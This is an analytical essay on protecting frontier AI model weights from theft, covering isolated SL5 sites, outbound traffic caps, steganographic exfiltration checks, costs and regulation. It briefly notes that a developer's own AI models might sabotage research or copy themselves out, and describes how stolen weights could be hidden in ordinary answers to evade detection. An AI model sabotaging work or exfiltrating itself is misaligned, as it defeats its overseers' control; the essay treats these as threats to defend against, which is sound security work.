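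The sceptics are probably right that no site can promise to stop every attempt. Thiergart calls SL5 "really, really hard" and promises only that defenders can make attacks much more expensive. But a defense can fail eventually and still be worth having. If the yearly chance of theft stays constant, the chance that the weights are still safe is:

chance still safe = (1 − yearly chance of theft) ^ number of years

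| Yearly chance of theft (invented) | Still safe after two years | Still safe after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% |

Nobody knows the real yearly chance of a leak at any site, but the table shows where the sceptics and the SL5 planners might agree. Given enough time, the weights are likely to leak from either site. The more secure site usually keeps them for two years, though, and by then newer models may have made them much less valuable.

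Weights are also easier to defend than most secrets. IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation. The sceptics' experience comes largely from protecting documents, passwords and plans, which a spy can memorize. Weights lose this advantage if a technician can walk out with a disk, so the searches at the door are as important as the cap on the network.

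A developer that accepts the sceptical view should keep fewer copies of the weights, plan how it would respond to a theft, and be wary of building a model that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands. The view does not justify using a shared cloud, because a state that could defeat an isolated site could defeat a connected one more easily, and the isolated site would still stop many routine state operations.

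### What separation does not fix

Every site buys its chips, cables and cooling equipment from outside suppliers. IAPS warns that attackers can tamper with this equipment before installation, and that AI data centers depend on some components made in China. Thiergart says there is no time to build a domestic supply chain before developers need SL5, so they will have to inspect what they buy. Bargaining with suppliers will not help much because, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, only a few companies sell the key AI hardware.

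A hidden component inside a disconnected site can't simply send the weights to its maker, but it could still damage a training run or shut equipment down on a chosen date. It could also store data that leaves the site when the part breaks and someone returns it under warranty. An isolated site should therefore destroy failed parts that have held readable data, even when the manufacturer wants them back.

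Moving to a private building removes the risk from the provider's employees, but not from the developer's own. Thiergart mentions an engineer at Google who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Because Google was working on its own designs, physical separation between customers would not have stopped him. Thiergart and colleagues add that a company's own AI models might one day try to sabotage research or copy themselves out. They treat this as another kind of insider threat, but their first draft does not yet address it separately.

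**Software and data from outside.** A training cluster needs new data, drivers and program libraries, and an attacker can hide something in any of them. The SL5 draft has the company send incoming data to a staging area physically separate from its internal systems. Automated tools search the data for harmful content, including text written to manipulate a model. Anything suspicious goes into quarantine, and people review all of it or a sample. The company also records which version of each tool checked which data, so that it can recheck the data when the tools improve.

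Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. RAND's inference site largely avoids this problem for software by deciding in advance what software it will run, although users' requests still come from outside. A research site cannot do the same because its staff need new code and data, and each delivery gives an attacker another chance to get something inside.

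## Accounting for copies that serve customers

Serving a model to the public usually requires copies of its weights at many sites, and each site has to accept requests from the internet. A developer could therefore train its model in a disconnected, shielded building and still have the weights stolen from an ordinary cloud region.

The two main documents on SL5 do not solve this problem. RAND's 2024 benchmark exempts weights in production use from its rule on isolated storage, and RAND says developers need more research before they can support production models at SL5. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues does not cover serving models to the public, since its SL5 Network has no publicly accessible components.

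### Every copy has to be secure

The number of copies grows with the number of users. Suppose that one group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and produces 50,000 tokens a second. (A token is a short piece of text, often about four characters.) A million people who each receive 50 tokens a second would then need 1,000 such groups. If the developer spreads these over 20 sites, and each site has an invented 2% chance per year of losing the weights:

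chance that at least one site leaks = 1 − 0.98^20 = 33.2%

A training cluster with a 0.5% risk of its own raises the total risk to 33.6%, so making that cluster perfectly secure would reduce the total by less than half a percentage point.

The calculation treats the sites as independent. Sites that share a control plane can fail together, which makes the total risk lower than 33%, but never lower than the risk at the weakest site. RAND makes the same point without numbers, warning that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive. A well-guarded copy on a classified government network is therefore no evidence that the model is safe, since a foreign state can target the copies that serve the public.

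Public sites also have more routes out, because products that search the web or run code need outgoing connections beyond the ones that carry answers.

### How the outbound cap works

If a site must have a connection, the developer can at least limit how much data leaves through it. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post on LessWrong, helped popularize this idea, though its author thinks many people had invented it independently.

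In Thiergart and colleagues' draft, the developer applies the cap to a Weight Enclave roughly as follows:

1. It can place systems that need large amounts of data from the model inside the enclave, alongside those that read the weights, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary.
2. It works out how much output has to leave, and how long a theft would have to take to be impractical.
3. Hardware at the boundary holds all outgoing traffic to a fixed rate. The hardware does not need to recognize an attack.

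The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the output people need, and calls for other controls where this is not true. Text for a small group of users fits the assumption well, but video does not. If a million users each watched a video stream of five megabits per second, the site would send out 625 gigabytes per second, enough to transfer a two-terabyte model in about three seconds. A developer might avoid this problem by having the guarded model send written instructions to a less sensitive video model that is not subject to the cap.

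### The arithmetic for a two-terabyte model

This illustration assumes four bytes per token and a cap that exactly matches legitimate output:

cap = users × tokens per second × bytes per token

public service: 1,000,000 × 50 × 4 = 200 megabytes per second

time to steal = 2,000,000 megabytes / 200 = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

The second case is a company that uses the model only for its own research, with 10,000 AI agents working at once. Together they produce two megabytes of output per second, of which 0.2 megabytes leaves the enclave if only a tenth has to.

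An attacker can also compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. The developer therefore has to base the cap on the compressed size. The last column assumes 16-fold compression.

| Use of the model | Cap | Time to steal the full file | Time after sixteenfold compression |
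|---|---|---|---|
| A million public users | 200 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 internal agents | 2 megabytes per second | 11.6 days | 17 hours |
| 10,000 internal agents, a tenth of output leaves | 0.2 megabytes per second | 116 days | 7 days |

All these times assume that the attacker takes the whole allowance. At a public service, a million people would then get no answers and would start complaining within minutes. An attacker who took only 1% of the allowance would be much harder to notice, but would need 100 times as long. For the uncompressed file, that is 11.6 days at the public service and more than three years with the 10,000 agents.

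However, a cap must in practice leave room for busy hours. If the developer sets it at twice the average traffic, an attacker could use the spare half to copy out the full file in the same 2.8 hours without interrupting service to customers. A cap alone is therefore a serious obstacle to theft at the scale of internal research, but a weak one for a mass-market service.

### Reducing what has to leave

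The 116-day figure depends on the agents sending out only a tenth of what they write. Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing this text before results leave the enclave. They also suggest combining results, or having the guarded model send high-level plans for experiments to less capable models outside the enclave, which would carry them out.

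The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and an agent that mostly writes long programs would have less to remove. Keeping the reasoning inside also gives a rival less material for distillation.

Compressing the remaining text would allow a tighter cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small open model to predict the text, so the sender needed to send only the information required to correct the predictions. With versions of the model tuned to particular topics, they compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their original size, or less than two bits per token.

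If each token takes two bits instead of four bytes, the million users need 12.5 megabytes per second, and stealing the full file at that rate takes almost two days. An attacker who compresses the weights sixteenfold cancels this gain and again needs only 2.8 hours. The method also requires the computers on both sides of the cap to make identical predictions, which current hardware does not guarantee.

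Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tested a more extreme method. A small model outside the cap drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model sends back only ten bits, one per question, and the small model revises its draft. Among problems that a stronger model could solve, this fixed 23% to 72% of the small model's mistakes on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

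These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The large model had access to the correct answer when it replied to the questions, which it would not have when serving a real customer. On the easier tests, the small model did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from the small model checking its own work. The team did not test open-ended tasks such as creative writing or advice, which make up a large part of chatbot use.

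### What monitoring adds

A cap gives defenders time, but they still have to notice the theft. Suppose they have a 5% chance of noticing it each day. A thief who needs 2.8 hours then almost always succeeds, one who needs 11.6 days succeeds about 55% of the time, and one who needs 116 days succeeds about 0.3% of the time.

The thief may hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to catch this. A model chooses each token using its calculated probabilities and a random number, which the computer generates from a starting value called a seed. A separate server can therefore repeat the calculation with the same seed and check whether it gets the same text. Small differences between machines sometimes change a token even without tampering, so the thief can hide data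 only in changes that look like these.

On a model with 30 billion weights, the check left a thief able to use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues calculate that, for a one-terabyte model with heavy traffic, this extends the time needed for the theft from about one day to more than 200 days. But the checking server needs its own copy of the weights and must be out of reach of an attacker who controls the main servers.

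A later paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), adapts the check so that defenders can run it after every answer indefinitely without the risk of false alarms growing. The adapted check quickly caught attackers who did not know the seed, but some who knew it and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for all 250 answers in the test.

At 0.03 bits per token, a thief who used every answer to the million users would need about four months to send the full file, or about eight days after sixteenfold compression. But a public service produces 250 answers very quickly, so a longer test might catch such a thief. Small secrets are a more immediate problem because a 32-byte key would fit in about 8,500 tokens at this rate, or a dozen long answers. Developers should therefore keep long-lived keys off the servers that generate answers.

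### Splitting the service among smaller sites

A developer could also divide the public service into 100 sites with 10,000 simultaneous users each. Each site would need a cap of only two megabytes per second, so stealing the full file from one of them would take 11.6 days instead of 2.8 hours.

But an attacker who controls all 100 sites can take a hundredth of the file from each and finish in 2.8 hours. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues give a similar example in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, and note that the theft could finish before anyone can intervene.

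Smaller sites therefore help only if the attacker has to break into each one separately. That would require separate passwords, signing keys and management systems for each site, and preferably some differences in software. Ordinary regions of one cloud share too much to meet this condition, as the attacks on Microsoft's identity systems showed.

Even with separate systems, 100 sites all need guarding and involve many more technicians. If each site has the same invented 2% risk, the chance that at least one leaks rises from 33% to 87%. The smaller caps should lower the risk at each site, but nobody has measured by how much. A few well-guarded sites seem easier to defend than 100 ordinary ones, although each would need a higher cap.

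### Keeping internal models apart from released ones

Another option is for the developer to keep its most capable internal model in an isolated cluster and serve released models from shared regions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a version of this called "differential security", which would give riskier internal models a stronger standard by default, at least enough to stop attackers in RAND's OC4 category.

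The SL5 draft focuses on automated AI research, which fits this division well, and it lets lower-risk models run outside the Weight Enclaves. Internal research also suits the outbound cap because the developer knows who the users are, needs few copies and can keep most of the output inside.

The internal model may also be the one a state most wants to steal. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argues that a country trying to reach the leading edge would have to steal a model before its release, because the developer is already months ahead by the time the public has it. If the stolen model can do AI research, it could also help the thief build the next one.

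Internal models other than the newest one also need protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists versions without safeguards, models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave in order to study them, and versions with extra skill in fields such as hacking. Developers may never test some of these for dangerous capabilities because they don't intend to release them. OpenAI's safety framework requires extra safeguards for internal models that reach its highest risk level, but this does little for a model that nobody has tested. The essay therefore recommends a complete inventory and an automated process for identifying which models need closer examination.

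### Whether released models are safe enough to lose

Dividing models this way makes sense only if losing a released model would do much less harm. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues propose stricter limits for more capable models, but acknowledge that this might add no benefit if all models above a certain size are extremely dangerous.

Stolen weights are still dangerous after a model is released to customers, because a thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Suppose a developer keeps a version of a model that does not refuse requests in an isolated cluster and serves the ordinary version from 20 cloud regions. A state can steal the ordinary version and remove the refusals itself, so the isolated cluster protects very little. Isolation is much more useful for an internal model that can do things no released model can.

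The protection may also be brief. Delaney and Acharya say that the models behind the major AI products spend months inside the company before release. If a model spends three months in the isolated cluster and then a year on sale, the cluster protects it for only a fifth of that time. On launch day, the developer copies the weights into ordinary regions, where a state that failed to break into the cluster can try to steal them.

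Those three months can still be worth protecting. Delaney and Acharya suggest giving security companies the new model before its release so they can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have it. A theft during that period would end this head start. If AI is speeding up AI research, a few months' lead could also be worth more than it is today. But if a country would be content with a model a few months old, the isolated cluster only delays the theft.

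Delaney and Acharya expected developers to keep more of their best models to themselves, perhaps never releasing some of them. Isolation would protect those models for as long as they mattered, but developers would give up the revenue from selling access to them.

It would probably be better to classify models by how much harm a thief could do with the weights, whether or not the models are on sale. A developer could release a very dangerous model to a limited group from one or two capped sites, and offer everyone else a weaker model from ordinary regions. With the two-megabyte cap in the illustration, each capped site could serve uncompressed text to about 10,000 people at once. A thief who compressed the weights sixteenfold and used the whole allowance would need only 17 hours to steal them, so the developer would need either monitoring that catches the theft in less than a day or fewer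 users.

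## Pricing separation and its effect on competition

An isolated cluster costs more than the same chips in an ordinary cloud region. The developer pays for stronger construction, dedicated management systems and vetted staff, and other customers can't use the cluster's chips when they are idle. Encryption may slow the chips, security rules may slow the researchers, and the site may open late.

Few public cost figures exist. The best-known total comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank IFP by Nevo, who helped write RAND's 2024 report. Nevo says that full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States would require "tens of billions in funding". The essay gives no breakdown, and the sum presumably covers whole data centers, so it does not show how much would go to security.

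Even the baseline cost of an AI data center is uncertain. According to Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends*, the cost per watt of a traditional cloud data center rose 5.5% in 2025, but extensive benchmark data for AI data centers is not yet available.

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives a better figure for the cost of delay. It models a 100-megawatt US data center and estimates that opening a year late would cost more than $500 million over the center's life, or more than 5% of its total value. The estimate was made with slow permits and grid connections in mind, but a site that waits a year for shielded rooms loses the same year of use.

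The evidence shows only that idle capacity affects cost. According to the Uptime Institute's *Where to deploy AI inference* (2026), the cost of each token a model produces depends mainly on how fully the operator uses its equipment.

| Part of the penalty | Published figure | Basis, or what drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | None known for the security premium | Shielding, interlocking doors, separate power conditioning |
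| Separate management systems | None known | Equipment, and engineers to run it |
| Vetted staff | None known | Background checks, escorts, two people present at all times |
| Idle capacity | None known for isolated clusters | The Uptime Institute calls utilization the main driver of cost per token |
| Performance overhead | "Minimal" | Nvidia's tests of its own chips |
| Slower research | None known | Signed code, no interactive work near the weights |
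| Delay | More than 5% of a site's value per year | Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model of one data center |
| Complete SL5 facilities | Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo's estimate, without a breakdown |

### An illustration for a $10 billion cluster

Suppose a cluster would cost $10 billion in an ordinary region. Isolating it adds 5% to the total construction cost, reduces use of the chips from 80% to 70%, and slows them by 5%. These percentages are invented. To get the same amount of work done, the developer pays:

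construction: 5% × $10 billion = $0.5 billion

idle capacity: 80% / 70% = 1.143, so 14.3% more capacity, or $1.43 billion

performance: 1 / 0.95 = 1.053, so 5.3% more capacity, or $0.53 billion

These costs multiply, because the additional chips also need secure rooms and encryption:

1.05 × 1.143 × 1.053 = 1.263, or $2.63 billion extra

Staff and management systems add less. If the site needs 200 more vetted people at $400,000 a year each, they would cost $0.4 billion over five years. A separate set of management systems might need $100 million of equipment and 50 engineers at the same pay, for a five-year total of $0.2 billion. The total penalty is then about $3.2 billion, not counting any delay or slowdown in research.

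The $0.5 billion construction figure may be too low. If computing equipment makes up 70% of the cluster's cost, the building with its power and cooling costs $3 billion, and $0.5 billion would cover a 17% increase. Nobody seems to have published how much shielding adds to the cost of a large liquid-cooled hall. But even a 50% increase would add $1.5 billion, about as much as the fall in utilization costs.

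Utilization matters most because a wide range of values is plausible and each further drop costs more than the last:

| Utilization of the isolated cluster | Extra capacity needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 0% | $0 |
| 75% | 6.7% | $0.67 billion |
| 70% | 14.3% | $1.43 billion |
| 60% | 33.3% | $3.33 billion |
| 50% | 60% | $6 billion |

Published figures can replace two of the guesses. If Nvidia is right about encryption, the $0.53 billion for performance falls close to zero. Applying the Carnegie percentage to this cluster gives a cost of at least $0.5 billion for each year of delay. That estimate is rough because it assumes the cluster is worth about what it cost.

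A delay costs much more if the chips have already arrived. Equipment worth $7 billion that loses its value evenly over five years loses $1.4 billion during a year in storage. The developer should therefore finish and inspect the secure rooms before it takes delivery of the accelerators.

### Clusters that already serve one customer

The largest training clusters, such as Stargate's Abilene campus and Project Rainier, already serve one customer. A developer that reserves a whole campus pays for idle chips whether or not the campus is isolated. If isolation doesn't change utilization, the $2.63 billion in the example falls to $1.05 billion. About half of that is for encryption in use, which a developer in a shared region needs even more, so it is hardly a cost of separation. The remaining $0.5 billion is for construction, plus the cost of staff and management systems.

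This reply works well for a cluster that only trains models, but less well for one with several uses. A developer can use the same chips to serve customers during the day and run experiments at night. Once it disconnects the cluster, it cannot use those chips even for its own public service. It could run long training jobs when the chips would otherwise be idle, but somebody has to test and sign the code in advance.

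A reserved campus also benefits from the provider's scale. The provider's engineers write one set of management software for all its sites, and its technicians share a stock of spare parts. The Uptime Institute says that hyperscalers have structural economic advantages from efficiency and scale. An isolated campus would keep some of these, such as bulk purchases of chips, but would lose others. On these assumptions, the extra cost for a large training cluster is therefore probably closer to $1 billion than $3 billion, though it could easily be higher for a site that serves customers with uneven demand.

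### How much time isolation would cost

Some critics argue that keeping frontier weights only on servers that can withstand attacks by a state would halt a company's training progress for months, if not years, because the company would first have to build the infrastructure. The SL5 Task Force's goal of making the switch in six months seems to conflict with this claim.

Both could be right, because the critics have in mind a developer that starts unprepared, whereas the Task Force assumes one that has already built secure rooms, vetted staff and influenced the design of its accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a company cannot influence a chip maker's plans retroactively. Six months is also the time needed to switch, and the developer might keep training on its old cluster for most of that time. But no laboratory has yet shown that it can meet this six-month goal.

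Anthropic's experience gives some support to both views. In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. On October 19, it reported that it had prototyped its key workflows under extreme security practices and had explored which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped operation. It plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

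The later update is consistent with the earlier doubts, since running a finished model in isolation is easier than moving a whole research program there. Anthropic says it did not focus on matching physical security controls in this work, so its prototypes are little help in estimating how long construction would take. It spent most of the effort running workloads to measure the loss of productivity. Results from such tests would be very useful, because lost productivity may cost a developer more than any item in the cluster example.

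The Task Force's rule on large transfers might prevent a developer whose electricity supply is divided among several sites from using all of it for one model. Developers sometimes spread a training run over several sites, which then exchange updates to the weights. The rule requires any transfer too large for an enclave's outbound cap to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues say their rule may make such training runs infeasible. They suggest, as a speculative alternative, that sites could use reinforcement learning and exchange updates by disk once a day.

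Compartmentalization, which limits each employee to the secrets needed for their own work, also slows research. A researcher who cannot see a colleague's results may repeat a failed experiment. RAND treats compartmentalization as a core principle for protecting research insights and says that higher levels of protection involve organizational trade-offs.

How much delay a developer can tolerate depends on its lead. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by four months. IAPS's *After Mythos* puts China's AI ecosystem roughly seven to eight months behind the US frontier. A developer that stopped for six months would lose its whole lead over open models and most of its lead over China. A closed rival in the same country may be much closer than either.

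A permanent slowdown can use up the same lead more gradually:

months lost per year = 12 × slowdown

If everyone else keeps the same pace, a developer slowed by 10% loses 1.2 months a year, and a four-month lead lasts more than three years. With a 30% slowdown, it loses 3.6 months a year, and the lead lasts about 13 months.

A short lead also weakens the case for spending heavily on security. If anyone can download a comparable model four months later, stolen weights give a thief only a four-month advantage. This argument is weaker for an internal model that is further ahead of the public ones.

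### Why a developer hesitates to go first

A developer pays the full cost of isolating its weights but bears only part of the harm if someone steals them. Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary planting a backdoor for use in wartime. The backdoor does not affect the company's profits in peacetime. IAPS likewise expects companies to invest too little in security because they do not bear the harm to national security or to competitors.

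Suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and isolation cuts the yearly chance of theft from 30% to 5%. Isolation is then worth $1.25 billion a year to the developer and $12.5 billion to everyone else. If it costs $2 billion a year, a developer that considers only its own losses won't pay for it, even though the total benefit far exceeds the cost.

Competition makes this worse, since a developer that isolates alone also falls behind while its rivals do not. The public gets less from its effort, too. If three developers have equally capable models and each has a 30% chance per year of losing the weights, an attacker can choose among them:

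nobody isolates: 1 − 0.70^3 = 66% chance that at least one model leaks

one isolates: 1 − 0.95 × 0.70^2 = 53%

all three isolate: 1 − 0.95^3 = 14%

The first developer to isolate its weights pays the full price of doing so and lowers the combined risk of theft by 12 percentage points. That figure holds if the thefts are independent and all the models are equally useful to a thief. A developer with a clear lead protects much more by isolating its weights, because a thief cannot get the same capability elsewhere.

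### What Anthropic's policy says about rivals

Anthropic responded to this problem in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24 and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could greatly help expert teams develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

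Anthropic's own plans include "moonshot" research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, which led to the prototypes described above. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, but did not lower any existing protection.

Anthropic said that it had met its ASL-3 standard alone and at reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's 2024 statement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. That statement supports the need for government help more than the need for rivals to act together, since an agreement among companies would not provide the missing technology. RAND has since said that SL5 sites for running finished models can be built now.

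A construction premium of a few percent is unlikely to decide a race between companies that spend this much, but losing four months could. Anthropic could therefore reasonably build secure rooms early without waiting for its rivals, and make only the slower working methods depend on what its rivals do.

Even if the whole industry followed the recommendations, its models would not necessarily reach SL5. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the model would not help anyone cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by top-tier states. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4, although a state would probably make stealing such a model a top priority.

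The policy adds that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Anthropic could then worry less about Google's executives while its weights are in Google's data centers, but the threat from foreign states would remain.

Anthropic kept the SL4 wording in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, and that version includes three commitments that depend on competitors. "Highly capable" here means that a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

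- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and clearly leads, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development if necessary.
- If all competitors that have or will soon have highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match them for its own highly capable models or delay.
- If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but may not delay. This applies whether or not anyone has a highly capable model.

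Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply. Laboratories do not publish their security levels, so Anthropic might never find out that a developer had matched its rivals' security. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That seems fair for isolation, since the only firm promises to delay depend on evidence that Anthropic may not be able to get.

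### Who sets the requirement, and who pays

A common standard would allow developers to isolate without falling behind one another. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They compare four approaches for AI, and the ratings are their own judgments:

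| Approach | Security it could achieve | Who takes part | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | High, including protection against states | All developers of high-risk models | High |
| Authorization to sell to the federal government | Medium | Developers that want federal business | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Volunteers | Low |
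| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Volunteers | None imposed |

Only the enforced standard would keep rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping the expense of isolation. It would require an act of Congress, and Mitch and colleagues expect it to impose the largest costs on industry. Authorization to sell to federal agencies might bring in enough revenue to pay for a few isolated sites that serve government customers. But a developer could decline that business if isolation cost more than the contracts were worth.

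Nevo's plan relies more on public money. Over two to three years, federal agencies would study whether an SL5 site is feasible, fund small pilots that run but do not train models, and then lead construction of full-scale sites with industry. The government would own the sites and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo also wants the government to share its anti-tamper technology with chip makers and to have the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises.

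Public funding would help provide what a standard alone cannot, such as tamper-resistant chips and testers with a state's abilities. However, Nevo's proposal leaves open whether companies would have to use the secure sites. A developer might still prefer a cheaper, faster region if its rivals stayed in one, or might not want its weights in a government-owned building. Public funding therefore works best with a requirement to use secure sites for certain models, which Mitch and colleagues' enforced standard could supply. The two proposals come from overlapping groups, as Nevo advised on the RAND report.

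The cost seems manageable for the industry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the largest US technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. If Nevo's "tens of billions" meant $30 billion, that would be 4.5% of one year's spending. Taxpayers have a reason to pay part of the cost because much of the benefit goes to the public, but full public funding would also subsidize the protection of companies' trade secrets.

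IAPS recommends a phased standard that starts with current best practice and later adds protection against states. Companies could use it to prove their security to investors, insurers and customers, which would offset part of the cost. IAPS also recommends that governments fund research on neglected problems, such as the signals that leak from AI chips. Some work on common standards has begun. In July, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the Task Force's SL5 draft and RAND's SL3 standard in the same workshop session, though neither document is binding.

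Someone should measure the cost of isolation before Congress requires it. IAPS proposes a small pilot for running models securely, partly to test feasibility and cost. The pilot's operators should publish its utilization and the staff time lost to security procedures, because the cluster example relies on invented figures for both. Regulators would learn less from the pilot about training, where delays are likely to be longer.

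A US requirement would not slow Chinese developers, so the US lead over China limits how long a delay the requirement can impose. If every American laboratory lost three months, their relative positions would stay the same, and by IAPS's estimate they would still be four to five months ahead of China.
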